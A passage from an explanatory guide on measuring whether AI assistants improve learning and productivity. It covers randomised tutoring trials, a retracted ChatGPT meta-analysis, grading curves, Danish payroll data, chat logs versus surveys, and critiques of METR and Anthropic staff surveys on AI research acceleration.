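The comparison group and the test also differ from trial to trial. The Harvard trial compared its tutor with a skilled teacher, while the others used books or websites as the comparison. The Middlebury test covered facts and concepts in an unfamiliar subject, which a chatbot can explain quickly. The Turkish exam required students to solve maths problems by themselves, which probably depends more on practice. No trial has varied all of these things separately, so these explanations remain plausible guesses. For a college, the most useful evidence will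 come from trials with students, material and tests like its own.

### Pooled results and a retraction

Buyers may instead see a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one average effect size. The most widely cited one on ChatGPT, by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan (2025), covered 51 studies. It reported an effect size of 0.867 for learning performance, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 81st percentile.

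*Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* later reported many errors in the figures that the meta-analysis took from the original studies. The journal published a *Retraction Note* on 22 April 2026. Government Technology reported that, according to the publisher, discrepancies "undermine the confidence the editor can place in the validity of the analysis". 404Media's headline, *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, is slightly misleading because the paper appeared in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, a less selective journal from the same publisher. The 0.867 is not reliable evidence that ChatGPT has a large effect on learning, though the retraction doesn't show that it has no effect.

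Pooling such studies creates problems that correct arithmetic would not have solved. In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) used Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis, which also had a favourable result, to show these problems, and made three main criticisms.

The first problem is that "using ChatGPT" can mean a guided lesson, an essay-writing aid or unrestricted access, so an average over all of them doesn't describe any particular product. The second is that the control group may differ in more than its lack of ChatGPT. If one class gets ChatGPT along with new exercises and extra feedback, and the other gets its usual lectures, the exercises or the feedback may have caused the difference. Researchers who compare teaching media have known about this problem for decades. Kestin and colleagues reduced it by giving both groups the same activities and much of the same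 feedback.

The third criticism is that many studies use outcome measures with no clear connection to lasting learning. The Turkish trial shows how much this can matter. Dividing the effects by the control group's standard deviation gives these effect sizes:

| | Practice with AI | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 0.48 | −0.19 |
| Guarded tutor | 1.26 | −0.01 |

A meta-analysis that used the practice scores to measure learning would record two large benefits from the trial, even though the trial found one loss in learning and no gains.

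Weidlich and colleagues conclude that researchers can't yet confidently attribute the reported gains to ChatGPT, and that pooled figures may be too high or too low. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) has since examined the comparisons behind both meta-analyses.

Contractor and Reyes also combined their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and got an average effect of 0.18. An effect of 0.18 is more believable than 0.867 and would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. But the experiments include both the loss of 0.19 in Turkey and a gain of 0.34 from an AI tutor based on the course text, so the average poorly predicts the effect of any one product.

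Statistical tests have so far done little to explain such variation. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant differences by subject, type of test, length of study or version of the model. This is only weak evidence that these factors don't matter, because the categories were broad and the studies differed in many ways at once.

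A college that receives a pooled figure can learn more by reading a few of the studies with the largest effects. It should check whether students still had the AI when they took the final test, and what the control group did during the study. If students had the AI during the test, the study measured assisted performance, even if its title mentions learning.

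## Using grades, pay and activity logs

Colleges already have grades for every student, employers have payroll records, and companies that sell assistants have logs of how people use them. Using these records takes little work, whereas a purpose-built test takes time to write and covers only the students who sit it. The records also include people who ignore surveys. Grades and pay matter to students and workers in their own right.

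Such records are most useful alongside random assignment. If the college randomly gives the study assistant to 200 of its 400 first-year students, it can compare the two groups' marks at the end of the year without asking anyone to do extra work. The main difficulty is that nobody designed these records for evaluating AI assistants. Teachers grade to certify and rank students, employers keep payrolls to pay people, and software companies keep logs to run and bill for a service.

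### A semester with an AI tutor

The preprint *AI Tutors in Higher Education* describes a semester-long randomised field experiment with about 450 undergraduates, some taught in person and some online. The AI tutor looked up relevant passages in approved material before answering (retrieval-augmented generation). Students completed surveys and tests at the start and end of the experiment. The tutor had no statistically significant effect on their interest, self-efficacy (belief in their ability to succeed), engagement or academic achievement.

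This trial is more relevant to a college than a 90-minute laboratory session is, because it followed students for a whole semester. But even with two groups of equal size, a trial with 450 students can estimate an effect size only to within about 0.2. It could easily have missed a benefit of 0.18, the average that Contractor and Reyes found across randomised experiments, though it would almost certainly have detected the 0.867 reported in the retracted meta-analysis.

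That trial measured achievement with tests. Rojas (2025), an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, also compared grades in a semester-long teaching experiment. One section of a course could use AI, with guidance, and another could not. According to Gizmodo's *This Professor Let Half His Class Use AI. Here's What Happened*, AI use didn't seem to affect exam scores or final grades, but students who had it rated the course much higher, especially for the instructor's preparation and use of class time. Rojas says these students also spent less time on homework and exam preparation. If so, they got similar results for less work, a benefit that grades don't measure. But the sample was small, much of the data was self-reported, and with only two sections, any other difference between them could look like an effect of AI.

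### How a curve can hide an improvement

Some teachers grade on a curve, giving a fixed share of the class each grade, so a student's grade depends on how everyone else did. Suppose the top two students in a class of six get an A, the next two a B and the last two a C. Suppose also that an AI assistant raises the mark of anyone who uses it by 8 points.

| | Nobody has the assistant | Everyone has it | Ana, Cem and Eva have it |
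|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80, A | 88, A | 88, A |
| Ben | 75, A | 83, A | 75, B |
| Cem | 70, B | 78, B | 78, A |
| Dan | 65, B | 73, B | 65, C |
| Eva | 60, C | 68, C | 68, B |
| Finn | 55, C | 63, C | 55, C |

When everyone has the assistant, every student improves by 8 marks but no grade changes. A college that compared this year's grades with last year's would conclude that the assistant had no effect.

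When only half the class has the assistant, the curve instead exaggerates its effect. If an A counts as 4 points, a B as 3 and a C as 2, students with the assistant average 3.67 and the others 2.33, a gap of 1.33 points. Half of that gap exists only because Ben and Dan dropped a grade, although their work was as good as before. If the teacher had given an A for any mark of at least 75 and a B for at least 65, the gap would have been 0.67. The college should therefore ask teachers for the marks they gave before applying the curve.

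Using marks also helps because grades are coarse. If each grade covers 10 marks and students are spread evenly within it, a gain of 3 marks moves only three students in ten up a grade, even though all ten improved equally. In a large trial the average grade would still rise, but in a small class chance variation could easily hide the change.

Teachers' standards differ too. One teacher might give an average of 72 to work that another would mark at 66. If only the first teacher's students have the assistant, the college could credit the assistant with 6 marks that came from generous marking. Drawing lots within each teacher's class to decide who gets the assistant avoids this, since both groups then face the same standard.

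### Coursework and supervised exams

The most serious problem with grades is that an assistant may have written some of the work, so coursework marks alone aren't enough to tell whether students learned more. In the talk *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?* (2026), a lecturer who had introduced an AI tutor reported that submissions "looked particularly strong this year", but didn't know whether students had learned more or only performed better.

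| | Coursework | Supervised exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | The student, an assistant or both | The student |
| What a higher mark is evidence of | Better assisted performance | Better unaided performance |
| What it can cover | Long projects, research and revision | What a student can do in a few hours |
| What it can miss | How much the student could do alone | Skills that need more time to show |

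The exam is therefore the better measure of learning, while coursework better shows how well students carry out long projects with AI, as many will do at work.

A final grade that combines the two can be misleading. Suppose coursework counts for 60 percent and the exam for 40 percent. If the assistant raises coursework marks by 10 and lowers exam marks by 5, the final mark changes by

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.

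The final mark goes up by 4 even though students can do less by themselves. This is a realistic worry because plain GPT-4 raised practice scores but lowered exam scores in the Turkish trial. The college should ask for the two marks separately.

### Danish payroll records

Payroll records can help show whether people who say AI saves them time end up working fewer hours or earning more. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in Denmark from 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including teachers, accountants and software developers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the main survey in late 2024. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, could link their answers to monthly records of their earnings and hours.

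In the first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), users reported saving an average of 25 minutes on each day they used a chatbot. Given how often they used one, this came to 2.8 percent of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. The average saving ranged from 0.6 percent for teachers whose schools did not encourage chatbots to 6.8 percent for marketing staff whose employers did.

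Chatbot users also earned more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor had employers who encouraged them. The gap was about 9 percent for users whose employers encouraged chatbots and about 4 percent for other users. Those gaps already existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they don't show that using chatbots raised pay.

To allow for this, Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's pay changed. Suppose users' pay rises from 109 to 115.5 while non-users' pay rises from 100 to 106. Users still earn 9 percent more, but both groups' pay has grown by 6 percent, so the estimated effect of chatbots is zero.

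The real estimates were also close to zero. By the end of 2024, the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or recorded hours. They detected no effect on earnings even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour per day of use.

Nobody assigned chatbots at random, so the comparison is valid only if users' and non-users' pay would have changed in step without chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard checked this against earlier years and adjusted for a slightly stronger upward trend among users. The comparison can also miss gains that everyone shares. If chatbots raised all workers' pay by 1 percent, the difference between the groups would not change. The researchers think such shared effects were small, partly because 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

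The one change in the records was that more users than non-users had switched occupation. By December 2024, users' hours in their most recent occupation had risen by about 4 percent of a full-time job, relative to non-users. Chatbots may have helped people to switch, or people who had just switched may have found chatbots especially useful.

### Why the time savings could still be real

The time savings may have been real even though pay and hours did not change. Payroll hours measure how long people work in total, so someone who saves an hour on emails and spends it on a report still works a 37-hour week. About 85 percent of these users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure.

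AI created some of the other work. In workplaces that did not promote chatbots, about 8 percent of users had taken on new tasks because of them, and the share was about twice as high in many workplaces that did. Quality checks and work on ethics or compliance made up 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks. Many teachers, for example, now had to detect homework written by AI. The value of the saved time to an employer therefore depends on what people did with it.

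Pay is an even less direct measure of time saved, because employers decide how much of any gain to share. The study rules out a raise as large as the full 2.8 percent gain. But the 2025 version estimated that only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. For a gain of that size, the raise would be about 0.1 to 0.2 percent, which is too small for the study to detect.

Pay also adjusts slowly. Most of these workers negotiated with their employers once a year, so someone who began saving time in mid-2024 may not have had a pay review before the records ended. But the study also found no significant effect in marketing or software development, where pay is more flexible, so slow adjustment is probably not the whole explanation.

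Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that users may also have overestimated how much time they saved, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Payroll records can't show whether workers spent the saved time on other tasks or never saved it, so someone would have to time the tasks to find out. The records are better evidence that using chatbots had not substantially raised workers' pay or cut their hours by the end of 2024.

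### Why surveys and chat logs disagree

An activity log is a record that software makes automatically, such as who opened an assistant, when, and what they typed. Unlike surveys, logs don't depend on anyone's memory. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that both leave a lot out.

Their survey asked working Americans for their occupation and showed them that occupation's ten most important tasks, taken from a US government database. Respondents marked the tasks they did, then those they used AI for. The researchers used four rounds of the survey, from between August 2025 and May 2026, to calculate the share of all AI use that went to each of 332 kinds of task. They compared these shares with figures derived from chat logs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

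| Source of the logs | Correlation with the survey, 332 kinds of task | Correlation with the survey, 37 broader groups |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The study compared the shares of different tasks without matching anyone's answers to their own chats, so these low correlations don't show that people misremember their AI use. The logs also correlated only weakly with one another (0.08 to 0.38).

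Much of the disagreement seems to come from how chats are sorted into tasks in the companies' data. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1 percent of use in the OpenAI data but only 0.1 percent in the survey. Many people edit at work, but the government database lists editing as a separate task only in occupations that employ 2.4 percent of workers. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to tidy up a contract would probably report using AI to draft legal documents, but a program that classifies the chat without data on the user's occupation may label it editing. In each of the three comparisons, one kind of task accounted for at least half of the total squared disagreement.

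Surveys and logs also count different things. The number of chats about a task is

people who do the task × share who use AI for it × chats per user.

Suppose 100 people at a company write reports and 20 fix software. Half of each group uses AI for one task each, but a report takes 2 chats and a software fault takes 20. A survey would find 50 people using AI for reports and 10 using it for software, while the logs would contain 100 chats about reports and 200 about software. Both counts are correct, but someone who treated chats as users would wrongly conclude that more people used AI for software than for reports.

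Each source also has gaps that the other can partly fill.

| | Survey | Chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| People | Includes people who don't use AI, but depends on who agrees to answer | Includes only users of one company's product, who may be unusual |
| Tasks | Covers only ten tasks per occupation | Covers any task, but often without the user's occupation or purpose |
| Amount of use | Records whether people use AI for a task, but not how much | Records how many messages or conversations there were |
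| Main source of error | Memory and honesty | The program that classifies the chats |

The OpenAI and Anthropic data also left out accounts that employers provide, which may be the ones people use most for work. OpenAI counts each message as a chat, while the other two companies count a whole conversation as one.

The college can make a more direct comparison than Bick and colleagues could. With students' permission, it could ask 100 of them how many days they used the study assistant last week and check each answer against that student's log. A student who reports five days but has only two in the log may have misremembered, or may have used another chatbot on the other three days. The college would have to ask the student which it was, because the seller's log covers only the study assistant.

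### Why heavy use is not evidence of benefit

The number of active users or messages is good evidence of adoption, and a college should worry if students stop using an assistant after a week. Sellers often report these counts as evidence that their product works, but people can use an assistant a lot without getting much out of it. If one assistant explains a problem clearly in 2 messages and another takes 6 because its first answers are confusing, the second will have three times as much activity for the same result.

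Employers can also raise usage without a benefit appearing in the records. In the Danish study, 41 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had tried them at work, compared with 76 percent of workers whose employers encouraged their use. Yet earnings changed no more for users who were encouraged than for users who were not.

*Interact more, learn more?* describes a randomised trial of an AI tutor in an introductory marketing course. The tutor made no significant difference to students' interest, self-efficacy or learning. Students who used it often did no better on these measures than those who used it rarely. Students who attended in person and those without jobs used the tutor more. If frequent users had got higher marks, it might have been because they had more time to study.

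Comparing heavy users with light users is a poor way to estimate an assistant's effect. The assistant could look harmful because struggling students use it most, or helpful because the keenest students do. As with timed tasks, the fair comparison is between randomly assigned groups.

Logs can then help interpret the result. Suppose students with access score 1 mark higher on average, and the logs show that 20 percent of them ever opened the assistant. If access made no difference to the rest, those who opened it gained about 5 marks on average. The college would then have reason to find out why so few tried it. If 90 percent had used it every week and the average gain was still 1 mark, encouraging more students to use it would be unlikely to help.

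## Asking better survey questions when outcomes cannot be measured

Suppose the college gave its staff an office assistant a year ago and must now decide whether to renew the licences. Nobody timed any jobs beforehand, the payroll doesn't show how staff spent their time, and many would refuse to work without the assistant, as some of METR's developers did. A survey may then be the only practical evidence. The same can be true when the work, such as a month of research, has no natural unit, or when the decision is due before a trial could finish.

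METR calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to benchmarks and randomised trials. They are cheap, they reach many kinds of worker, and companies can easily run them internally. Their worst flaw is that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. Better questions make this easier, but the college should still time some of the work if it can.

### Speed gain and value gain

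Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, about their speed gain and value gain from AI. The speed gain is the time a worker's tasks would have taken without AI, divided by the time the tasks took with it. The value gain is the value of the work someone produced with AI, divided by the value of what they would have produced in the same period without it. Respondents judged value by what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

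The median speed gain was 3x, while the median value gain was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. METR had expected a difference because AI leads people to take on unimportant tasks that have become quick to do.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week (an example adapted from METR). AI makes no difference to her usual work, but it lets her build a dashboard for her data in 4 hours instead of 120. The dashboard is only about as useful as 6 hours of her usual work.

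| | Hours with AI | Hours the same tasks would take without AI | Value, in hours of usual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual work | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Dashboard | 4 | 120 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 156 | 42 |

Her speed gain is 156/40, or 3.9x. Without AI she would have spent all 40 hours on her usual work, so her value gain is 42/40, or 1.05x. Both figures are correct, but the speed gain does not mean that she produces almost four times as much useful research.

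The speed gain also depends on which tasks she counts. If she counted only the tasks she would have done anyway, the gain would be 1x. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's staff surveys count everything they did with AI, which would make their estimates too high.

The value gain can be larger than the time gain. If the dashboard exposed a mistake that would have wasted a month of her time, the dashboard might be worth 160 hours of usual work, and her value gain would be 196/40, or 4.9x. Value is closer to what an employer wants to know, but harder to judge than time.

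### How far to trust the answers

METR asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of people's work. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of that value they would have produced in the month without AI. The two answers should agree, because someone who would have needed two months would have produced half the value in one, but they differed noticeably. METR also asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, an employer would have to hire as a replacement. It expected higher numbers from this question because splitting work between people makes it less efficient, but the answers weren't clearly higher.

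The typical worker's output was worth 40 or 100 percent more with AI, depending on the question. A seller who asked all three questions could choose to publish only the most favorable answer.

Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. People who used AI more reported larger gains. If they were also more likely to respond, the median reported gains are too high for technical workers in general. About 70 percent of participants received an average of $200, so paying people doesn't guarantee a good response rate.

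METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group. They may have been more accurate, because they knew that developers in METR's early-2025 trial had overestimated their gains. They may also have overcorrected for that result, or done work that AI helped with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but the survey can't show which is right because nobody measured the staff's output.

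METR also examined seven people who answered at least 10x to two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could check, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more, thought one had increased the quantity of work more than its value, and had too little information about the other two. Two checkable cases are too few to estimate how often people exaggerate, and METR chose them for their extreme answers. They are still a good reason to report medians, which a few very high answers barely affect.

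Respondents answered fairly consistently. METR removed only 10 of the original 359 for suspicious answer patterns, and answers to the value questions were moderately correlated. But someone who believes that AI has doubled the value of their work will give similar answers to similar questions whether or not the belief is true. Looking back to March 2025, around when METR's trial recorded a slowdown, the median respondent estimated a value gain of 1.3x.

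### Staff surveys at AI companies

AI developers have used such surveys to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets it when its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. A survey whose answers range from 1.4x to 3x depending on the question is poor evidence of whether a company has reached 2x.

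Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, tests and risks. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reported a survey of heavy users with a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a post by Hjalmar Wijk that wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong. METR notes that the survey had fewer than 20 respondents. With 18 respondents, one person answering 20x instead of 2x would raise the mean by 1x.

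For Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a survey of 16 staff was Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not automate AI research, because the model was already near the ceiling on most of the relevant tests. The key question was whether it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identified several problems:

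- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen people who put the chance at 1 percent and sixteen who put it at 45 percent would have produced the same result.
- The heading above the question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which may have encouraged low answers.
- Five people at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But following up only the high answers can only lower the result, since anyone who had answered too low got no such chance to reconsider.

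Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In the next, larger survey, in March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much Claude Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median was 4x. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. Surveying more people doesn't remove a shared tendency to overestimate.

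The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) combines self-reports with other evidence. It includes a summary by METR (2026), which judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this judgment mainly on the model's performance on one research task, along with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

The same card reports estimates of how participants would have done without the model in an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the result that 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days. The graders were not judging their own work, which makes the claim more believable, but their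 figure is also an estimate and not a recorded time.

Informal polls at Anthropic produced a much higher number, an average of about 12x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October 2026 staff used emoji reactions on Slack to say how much faster the most capable internal model made their own work. METR, which was investigating the company at the time, treated the polls as very loose evidence. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

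The 12x and the 2x could both be right. Suppose a researcher spends half of a project working and the other half waiting for computers to train a model. If AI makes the researcher's work 12 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54 percent, of its former time, so it is only about 1.8 times faster. The figures also have different baselines, because the polls were about a model's effect on a person's work, while METR compared the company's recent progress with its earlier progress.

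### Questions people can answer

METR's main advice to AI companies is to define the quantity they want to know and to ask about value instead of speed. The college can apply this by asking its staff about a particular piece of work:

1. What was the last job you finished with the assistant's help?
2. How long did it take, including writing prompts and checking the answers?
3. How long do you think it would have taken without the assistant?
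4. Would you have done it at all without the assistant? If not, what would you have done instead?
5. How much would it have mattered to your team if nobody had done it?
6. How pleasant or unpleasant was it to do the job this way?

Asking for the last job stops people from choosing the one where the assistant helped most. It also gives them something recent to remember.

The second and third questions ask for the two times separately, as the Department for Business and Trade's diaries did, which makes an unlikely guess easier to spot. The college can't check a report that says only that someone saved two hours, but if the person says that a routine letter took 10 minutes and would otherwise have taken 130, a colleague who writes such letters can judge whether that is believable.

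The fourth and fifth questions address the dashboard problem. A job that nobody would have done without the assistant, such as making the civil servant's newsletter picture, saves no time, so whether it was worth doing depends on the value of the result.

The last question separates liking from benefit. Without it, people who enjoy using the assistant may exaggerate the time it saves, and some may do so even with it. Asking what people would pay mixes liking and benefit again, since someone might pay to avoid tedium even if AI saved no time. METR's median respondent would have given up an estimated 29 percent of salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR considers its payment data weak, partly because the choice was hypothetical. It suggests actually removing some people's access for a month.

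The form should let people type a number, including zero or a negative one. The bands in the UK government's Copilot survey gave people no way to report that Copilot had slowed them down. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks staff to recall what share of their work involved AI 12 months earlier, in bands of 20 percentage points, so people with shares of 41 and 59 percent would tick the same box. It also asks for respondents' names, which makes it possible to follow them over time but may discourage them from criticising their employer's product. A random code would allow the same tracking without that risk.

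The college should keep the form short, since many of METR's participants complained of fatigue. If the college asks about overall value, it should word the question in two equivalent ways and publish both results. The gap between the results gives an idea of how much the wording matters.

### Managers and people who don't reply

METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the gains among a company's employees. A manager can compare several people's work and may notice that reports arrive sooner but need more correction. METR expects such answers to be less biased but hasn't shown that they are. A manager who chose the assistant has a reason to defend it, and one who rarely sees the work may only repeat what staff say. The college should therefore ask managers about things they can observe, such as how long requests wait for a reply, and report their answers separately.

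Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* places more weight on employees who understand exactly what each measure of AI's benefit means, and have thought about the subject, than on an unbiased sample. It also suggests that a third party run the surveys. Informed respondents are a sensible choice for a difficult question about the pace of research, but a poor one for estimating the average saving among a college's staff, because the people who have thought most about AI are probably unusual users of it.

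Whoever answers, the college should report how many people it invited and how many replied. Suppose it invites 2,500 staff and 1,000 reply, reporting an average saving of 60 minutes a day. It could then telephone a random 50 of the others with a shorter version. If those 50 report 30 minutes on average, the estimate for all staff is

0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42 minutes.

This corrects for who replied. It doesn't show whether anyone's estimate was accurate.

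### Correcting the average with a measured subsample

To check accuracy, the college can measure the outcome for a random subsample of respondents. It picks 100 of the 1,000, and their average reported saving is also 60 minutes. For four weeks, a coin toss each morning decides whether each of them may use the assistant that day. A timer records how long they spend on an agreed list of daily jobs. On average, the jobs take 20 minutes less on days with the assistant.

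The 100 were a random sample and gave the same average report as everyone else, so the best estimate of the average for all 1,000 is also 20 minutes. That is a total of about 333 hours saved a day, compared with 1,000 hours based on the survey answers.

The reports in the subsample will usually differ a little from the overall average. The college can allow for this with the formula

corrected saving = m + b(R − r)

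where m is the average measured saving in the subsample, r is its average reported saving, R is the average reported by all 1,000, and b is how much the measured saving rises for each extra minute reported. Here R and r are equal, so the answer is simply m. If the 100 had reported 66 minutes and b were 0.2, the corrected figure would be 20 + 0.2 × (60 − 66), or 18.8 minutes.

The correction is only as precise as the measurements. Suppose the measured savings of the 100 people have a standard deviation of 50 minutes. The standard error is then 50/√100, or 5 minutes, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 30 minutes a day per person, or 167 to 500 hours a day for all 1,000 staff. Measuring 400 people instead would halve the width of the interval, but surveying thousands more would hardly change it.

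The survey can make the estimate more precise if people who report larger savings actually save more. With a correlation of 0.8 between reported and measured savings, using all 1,000 reports would reduce the standard error from 5 minutes to about 3.3. With a correlation of 0.3, it would fall only to 4.8, so timing the 100 people without a survey would have been nearly as informative.

Refusals can undo the benefit of drawing lots. Suppose 30 of the 100 refuse to give up the assistant, and the other 70 save 20 minutes. The average for all 100 is 14 minutes if the 30 save nothing, and 32 if they save the 60 minutes they report. Staff may also put off tedious jobs until a day when they have the assistant, which would make those days look slower. Deciding in advance which jobs are due each day reduces this problem.

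The college should be careful about applying the correction to other groups. The 1,000 people reported an average saving of 60 minutes when the true average was 20, so they overstated it by 40 minutes, or threefold. If the library staff report saving 30 minutes, subtracting 40 would put their true saving at −10 minutes, while dividing by three would put it at 10. The two averages fit both rules equally well, so the college would have to time some librarians to find out. People who never answered the survey may differ too, and the subsample can't show whether they do because it includes none of them.

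Anthropic faced a similar problem when it used a language model to estimate how long people's tasks would take. It checked the estimates against recorded times for software tasks, with promising results, and then used the method to compare time savings across occupations. The check is good evidence that the estimates are accurate for software work, but much weaker evidence for teaching or law.

A correction can also go out of date. If a better version of the assistant raised the true saving to 40 minutes and staff still reported 60, dividing their answers by three would give 20, half the right figure. Staff may also answer differently once they hear that they overestimated, as METR's employees perhaps did. If they reported 25 minutes while still saving 20, the old correction would reduce an almost accurate answer to about 8. The college should therefore time a new random group after any major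 update, and before using the old correction on a new survey.
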